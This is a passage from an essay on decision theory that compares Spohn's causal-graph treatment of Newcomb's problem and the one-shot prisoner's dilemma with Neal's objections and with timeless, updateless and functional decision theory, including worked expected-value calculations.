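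Spohn could reply that he was not yet fully rational about the problem, and that his claim is about people who are. This reply is not viciously circular, even though it explains the early commitment to one box by the rationality of one-boxing. The graph needs only some early commitment, to one box or to two, and the calculation then shows which is better. But you could not have compared $990,000 with $11,000 before you heard of the problem, and by the time you can, your commitment has already influenced the prediction. The comparison shows which commitment you should hope to find in yourself. If you find a commitment to two boxes, the comparison gives you no reason to override it, because the million is almost certainly missing.

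Neal (2026), a statistician, objects to the premise in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, where he tries to describe Newcomb problems that could take place in reality. In his version, you pass through an examination room, the predictor fills the boxes, and you then go to a second room, where you have plenty of time and, if you like, pencil and paper. You may have considered the question before, but you are free to reconsider it and reach a different conclusion. Neal means "free" in the everyday sense, which does not require your choice to be undetermined. He thinks Spohn's view conflicts with the common-sense idea that people can change their minds in this way.

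In the toxin puzzle, Spohn answers that someone who can reopen a question never decided it. That answer does not help him here, because it implies that many participants in Neal's second room had not decided when the predictor examined them. If she predicts these people correctly too, she must be reading something other than a decision, such as their education or habits of reasoning. These cause the later decision, and Eells's graph represents them better than Spohn's.

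Neal's own conclusion depends on how the predictor works. A predictor who relies on statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, but he argues that the rational choice is then to take both. He thinks a predictor would have to simulate your thoughts to achieve near-perfect accuracy. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation, so your choice may determine what goes into the box. CDT then recommends one box. As an illustration with figures that are not Neal's, suppose that you care only about the real participant's money and think it equally likely that you are either. One-boxing has a 50 percent chance of putting $1,000,000 in the box and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000, an expected gain of $499,500. In this case Neal reaches Spohn's answer without an early commitment, because a choice made during deliberation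 can still influence the prediction.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair the premise rather than replace it. They agree with Spohn that one should take one box but find it artificial to place the whole decision at the time of the examination. They see a decision as a process that begins before the prediction and ends with the act, and they identify its first stage as the common cause. In their view, the stages form a single process because a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices cohere over time.

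They compare the choice of boxes with the follow-through of a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight. A golfer with a sore shoulder might therefore plan to stop swinging right after impact, but she will hit bad shots, because human bodies can't produce a good first half of a swing without the second. A player who means to take both boxes at the last moment will likewise show signs of it in her interview with the predictor. They contrast her with a friend who replaces her just before the show without having been interviewed. The friend should take both boxes, and they object that the usual argument for doing so treats the two players alike.

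The amendment makes Spohn's view more plausible psychologically, since nobody needs a finished decision about a problem she has never heard of. It is less successful against Neal. Viger and colleagues allow that a player may change her mind several times after the interview, but they hold that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last instant would break with her own psychological history and so be irrational. Yet people often change their minds because they have met a good argument, and doing so is rational. The golf swing comparison supports starting out with a plan to take one box, but it leaves open whether to keep to that plan when a new reason appears after the prediction. If a bee stings the golfer just after impact and she drops the club, the shot is still good. A plan to stop spoils the shot because it affects the swing before the club meets the ball.

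They also go further than Spohn's criterion allows. They would take one box even if the predictor had made her prediction in the remote past, because she would have foreseen a chain of causes that ends in the player's choice. The common cause would then lie far outside the player's mind, where Spohn ignores it.

A reader unsure which graph is right might weigh the two, though Spohn does not. Let s be your probability that Spohn's graph is right and Eells's is wrong. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing on Spohn's graph and $1,000 less on Eells's, so it has the higher expected value when s is above about 0.001. On this reasoning, you should take one box even if you think Spohn is almost certainly mistaken. A two-boxer will reply that s is zero for any choice you are still making. If you decided before the prediction, you are now only finding out what you decided, and if you still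 have a decision to make, it comes too late to influence the predictor.

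## Two similar prisoners: Spohn compared with timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in Newcomb's problem, both parties have a stake in the outcome, and each has to predict the other while deciding what to do. Spohn therefore calls the game a two-sided Newcomb's problem in his 2003 paper. AI alignment researchers later developed timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT), three related theories that also favour taking one box. Cooperation between similar players is easier to derive in these theories than in Spohn's, because they explain the similarity differently.

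*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a dilemma between you and a psychological twin. You both know that you reason in the same way, from the same considerations. You choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The table shows your payoffs, and your twin's mirror them.

| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
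| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with the twin in the predictor's place. Let m be the probability that your twin does the same as you, whichever act you choose. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000m, and defecting is worth $1,000m + $1,001,000(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m exceeds 0.5005. When m is 0.9, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000. But if you hold fixed the probability that your twin cooperates, defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever that probability is.

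The theories differ on when you may use m. EDT always allows it, and standard CDT does not allow it here because your act does not influence your twin's. Spohn and the alignment theorists use it only when the right sort of connection explains the match.

### An equilibrium with correlated acts

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing her own act while the others keep to theirs. In the prisoners' dilemma, joint defection is the only one. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the players' acts to be correlated, for example by a chance device that gives each an instruction. But a player who considers disobeying her instruction still assumes that her disobedience gives her no evidence about the other player, so joint defection remains the only solution.

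Spohn changes that assumption. He starts with a joint probability distribution over the pairs of acts that Ann and Bob might choose, and calculates the expected payoff of each act conditional on performing it. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that has positive probability does at least as well, by this measure, as the player's other acts. For Ann, with payoffs u, this means that for every act aᵢ with positive probability and every alternative aⱼ:

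Σₖ p(bₖ | aᵢ) u(aᵢ, bₖ) ≥ Σₖ p(bₖ | aⱼ) u(aⱼ, bₖ)

The same must hold for Bob. But if both players are certain to cooperate, the probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined. Spohn's official definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that approach the equilibrium and give every pair of acts a positive probability. The inequality must hold in the limit.

The following calculation, which is not Spohn's, shows that joint cooperation qualifies in the twins' game. It gives joint defection a small probability ε, each of the two mismatched outcomes ε², and joint cooperation the rest. As ε approaches 0, the probability that your twin matches your choice approaches 1, whether you cooperate or defect. In the limit, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting.

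Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as every Nash equilibrium is. One can show this by letting each twin cooperate with a small probability, independently of the other. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exist, so meeting it shows that joint cooperation is stable for players who expect their acts to match, but not that they ought to expect this.

There are also equilibria in between. In the game Spohn uses, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In one equilibrium, each player cooperates half the time, and they choose the same act three-quarters of the time. Cooperating and defecting then both have an expected payoff of 1.5, so neither player has a reason to prefer one. Joint cooperation is the best equilibrium for both players.

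Spohn first thought of these equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them as nonsense, because Ann's act seemed to depend on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's, which would be a causal loop.

### How could separate prisoners influence each other?

By 2003, Spohn had found a way to avoid the loop. Ann's act does not influence Bob's, but their decisions influence each other, so he draws a double arrow between the two decision nodes. He treats each decision as extended in time, so that influence can pass back and forth, as it might between two people in conversation. He admits that the double arrow goes beyond the graphs he had previously allowed. But if Ann's decision influences Bob's, his earlier method still applies. Removing her decision node leaves an arrow from her act to Bob's decision, and she may use m.

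Spohn thinks rational players should see their decisions as entangled even without communication, since only then can each of them maximise conditional expected utility. The obvious objection is that the prisoners sit in separate cells. Spohn grants that one may model them as isolated, and that joint defection is then the only rational outcome, but he replies that one need not model them this way.

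He tests this reply in an imaginary dialogue with a sceptic. The sceptic complains that the players seem to be choosing whatever beliefs would benefit them most. Spohn's spokesman denies this, saying that the players believe in their common rationality and that this belief has consequences. When the sceptic asks how decisions can become entangled without any signals, the spokesman replies that photons can become entangled without them too.

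The sceptic then asks why Ann shouldn't break away and leave Bob to cooperate alone. The spokesman calls this the hardest question of all. In the toxin puzzle, someone who isn't fully committed loses the reward herself, whereas Ann would harm Bob and apparently not herself. He suggests that there may be joint commitments that it is irrational to break. Although Spohn called anything but cooperation irrational earlier in the paper, the spokesman now says that cooperation need not be the only rational choice in a single game, as long as the players may see themselves as entangled.

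Common rationality gives the players a reason to expect matching acts. But joint defection is also a match, as Spohn notes in reply to a simpler argument that players in the same situation must act alike. Two people can also reach the same conclusion without either influencing the other, in which case Bob would have reached his even if Ann had concluded something else.

Spohn doesn't discuss exact copies, but one can apply his rules to them. Suppose the twins are alike because of a shared origin and have never interacted. The origin is a common cause of both decisions, like the unspecified factor X in Eells's graph of Newcomb's problem. Ann's decision has no effect except her own act, so removing it from the graph adds no arrow from her act to Bob's, and she should defect. If instead one person makes up her mind and is then copied, a single decision causes both acts, and she should decide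 to cooperate.

The abstract of Spohn's paper fairly describes it as an attempt to rationalise cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. He shows that cooperation can be rational for players whose decisions influence each other, but not that the decisions of isolated prisoners influence each other.

Later authors have kept Spohn's equilibrium but explained the correlation differently. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies a generalised version of the equilibrium to agents who may be too far apart ever to interact. The correlation comes from similarities in the agents' decision algorithms and situations, not from earlier contact.

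Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. They prove that every one of Spohn's dependency equilibria can be formulated as a "correlated embedded equilibrium", one of a family of concepts they introduce for such agents. Their convergence theorem is about a different member of the family, in which each agent responds well to its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about how similar the others are, so it does not show that learning leads to dependency equilibria.

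### A node for the computation

TDT, which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed in 2009 and 2010, doesn't require either twin to influence the other. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, explains TDT's main idea with two calculators. Mayan engineers build a multiplying machine out of cords and pegs. Cartographers in China, who have never had contact with the Mayans, automate the abacus. Both groups enter 758,439 and 990,452.

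You haven't worked out the product, so you think its third digit is as likely to be odd as even. If you learn that the Chinese machine shows an odd digit, you should be almost certain that the Mayan machine does too. But in a causal graph with no connection between the machines, their outputs are independent, so your probability that the Mayan machine shows an odd digit stays at 50 percent.

A common physical cause doesn't solve the problem. Suppose you inspect both machines and find that both multiply correctly. Learning what made them alike would then give you no more information about their outputs, so the outputs are independent again in the graph. Yet you still don't know the product, and you still expect the machines to agree. TDT therefore adds a logical node for the product, with an arrow to each output. The outputs keep separate nodes because one of the machines might have a fault.

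TDT treats the agent's own decision as the result of a computation. In the twins' game, one logical node has arrows to both acts. The agent considers each value the node could have and compares the results. If the twins never make mistakes, "cooperate" gives her $1,000,000 and "defect" gives her $1,000.

Spohn's decision node is a state of one person, so two twins have two nodes. He says the node need not be a mental event with a date, but it can affect other people only through causes. A logical node has no place or time, and both twins share one. As *notes on can you control the past* points out, cooperation requires only that the other player run the same decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind.

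### Subjunctive dependence

In FDT, the successor to TDT, Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator there shows, her notes also subjunctively depend on the calculation. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

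Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether subjunctive dependence is just a common cause, since any two calculators on Earth share some history. They reply that two calculators on opposite sides of the universe would also agree, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Altair's example answers the objection that the two civilisations still share a remote physical past, because the outputs remain linked for someone who already knows everything relevant about how the machines work.

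FDT differs from CDT in which variable the agent sets. Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, P her beliefs, and G her graph of what depends on what. In the version of CDT that uses causal graphs, she chooses the act a that maximises E[V | do(act = a), x], where "do" means setting a variable and truncating the graph above it. In FDT she chooses the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)], so she sets the output of her decision procedure instead of her bodily movement.

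MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use two programs with identical source code to explain the contrast. A computer compiles the code (translates it into runnable form) once for each player. A causal theorist imagines the code compiling differently only for her own program, and defects, whereas a functional theorist imagines it compiling differently wherever it occurs, and cooperates.

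The second kind of change is hard to make sense of. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", it does so as a matter of logic, so the agent has to reason about what would follow if a logical truth were false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and say that working out how to discover these dependences is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn them. Spohn's arrows don't have this problem, because someone could test whether Ann's decision influences Bob's by changing hers and seeing what happens to his.

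The gap matters little for perfect copies but more for people who are merely similar. If two students of the same teacher choose alike 60 percent of the time, the expected payoff is $600,000 conditional on cooperating and $401,000 conditional on defecting, so EDT favours cooperating. Before recommending either act, a functional decision theorist must find out how much of the agreement comes from a shared way of reasoning and how much from other causes, such as a shared temperament. FDT doesn't yet include a method for doing so.

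| Theory | When you may use m | Isolated copies with a shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Your act influences your twin's | Defect |
| EDT | Your act is evidence about your twin's | Cooperate |
| Spohn | Your decision influences your twin's act | Defect, if one applies his rules as above |
| TDT, FDT | The same computation produces both acts | Cooperate |

Academic philosophers have been slow to take up FDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because serious problems remained after an earlier round of changes. Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong.

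A causal theorist would find it hard to accept what FDT recommends in one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. Both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 when you see that both boxes are full. If you then see that both are full, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, although you can see that taking it would cost you nothing.

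Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people inclined to take both boxes will find the second one empty 99 times in 100. They add that such people would gladly commit in advance to taking only one, and that a good theory should not make its followers wish to abandon it. These are good reasons to become someone who leaves the $1,000, but a causal theorist can accept them and still ask what you gain by leaving it once the million is in front of you.

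### Choosing a policy before looking

FDT's answer for transparent boxes comes from an idea it shares with UDT. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm that knows its own source code, receives all its memories and perceptions as input, and must choose an output. An updateless agent chooses a policy that settles what to do for every input it might receive. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, an agent using UDT in effect asks what it would have committed itself to before making any observations.

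MacDermott and colleagues distinguish this idea from the logical node. An updateless version of CDT takes one box even when the boxes are transparent, but it still defects against a twin, because choosing a policy does not connect the two players.

Spohn's theory has neither a logical node nor a rule for choosing policies, but an early decision can sometimes have the same effect as a policy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, you gain nothing by paying. Followers of CDT and EDT know in the desert that they won't pay, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them there.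 FDT recommends paying.

Spohn does not discuss the hitchhiker, but the case is close to the toxin puzzle. If you make up your mind in the desert, your decision influences both the driver's judgement and what you do in the city. Suppose she is equally accurate about payers and non-payers. Deciding to pay then has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or $10,990, while deciding not to pay has an expected cost of $990,000. By Spohn's reasoning, you should decide to pay and not reopen the question later. You also hear the offer before the driver judges you, so he doesn't need to claim, as he does for Newcomb's problem, that you were committed before you heard of the choice.

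MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's 2012 paper and "updateful FDT", a variant of FDT that takes observations into account in the ordinary way. An agent following this variant takes both boxes when they are transparent, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as equivalent to refusing to pay the driver. The comparison might therefore suggest that Spohn's hitchhiker would refuse to pay. But she makes her decision in the desert, whereas that agent decides after looking into the boxes.

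Counterfactual mugging is harder for Spohn. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $1,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid her $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the $100. Before the toss, with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, and UDT recommends paying. TDT recommends refusing, despite its logical node. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, this kind of failure is why UDT and FDT replaced TDT.

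If you knew about the game before the toss, Spohn's method would presumably favour deciding then to pay, since that decision could influence the prediction. If you first hear of the game when the predictor asks for money, the answer is unclear. Spohn could say that a rational person had been committed to paying all along. But his procedure compares acts by your present beliefs, and you now know that the coin landed tails. Even if an arrow runs from your act to the prediction, the prediction could have earned you money only on heads. To recommend paying, Spohn would need a rule for judging the commitment by your earlier beliefs. That rule would be part of the general rule for several decisions, and he said in 2012 that nobody had one.

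### Did Spohn discover timeless decision theory?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, wrote in a 2012 post, *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, that Spohn had discovered TDT first, as a variant of CDT. He pointed out that Spohn and Yudkowsky both draw causal graphs of Newcomb-like problems, add a node for the process of deciding, cut that node off from its causes, and choose the value with the highest expected utility. He also noted major differences in their motives and in how they developed the idea.

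Yudkowsky rejected the claim in the comments. He argued that similar conclusions are easy to find in a field as varied as philosophy, and that people who favoured cooperation but could not quite formalise why had not invented TDT. He also denied that TDT artificially cuts a decision off from its causes. Knowing your algorithm, but not yet its output, is supposed to make those causes uninformative. Muehlhauser amended his description to allow for this, but the following year Altair described TDT as severing the connections above the logical node.

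The complaint about formalising is unfair if Yudkowsky meant it for Spohn, who had defined an equilibrium and a procedure for reducing graphs. Wei Dai made a better objection in the same discussion. He agreed that the two theories look very similar, but said that Spohn could not give a good argument for cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. Spohn lacked the idea of a decision as an algorithm, and the idea of a logical correlation between instances of the same algorithm.

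The dialogue in Spohn's 2003 paper supports Dai, since Spohn's spokesman has to appeal to photons where TDT has its logical node. Muehlhauser's claim is more accurate for Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the same expected payoffs for one-boxing and two-boxing as Spohn's graph gives.

Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn's 2012 paper among several works with ideas "reminiscent of FDT". They make more use of his 1977 paper, which argued against assigning probabilities to one's own acts. An evidential theorist who is certain that she will take a $1 bill cannot consider what would happen if she took the $100 bill beside it, because she gives that act probability zero. They cite Spohn for this point and use it against EDT.
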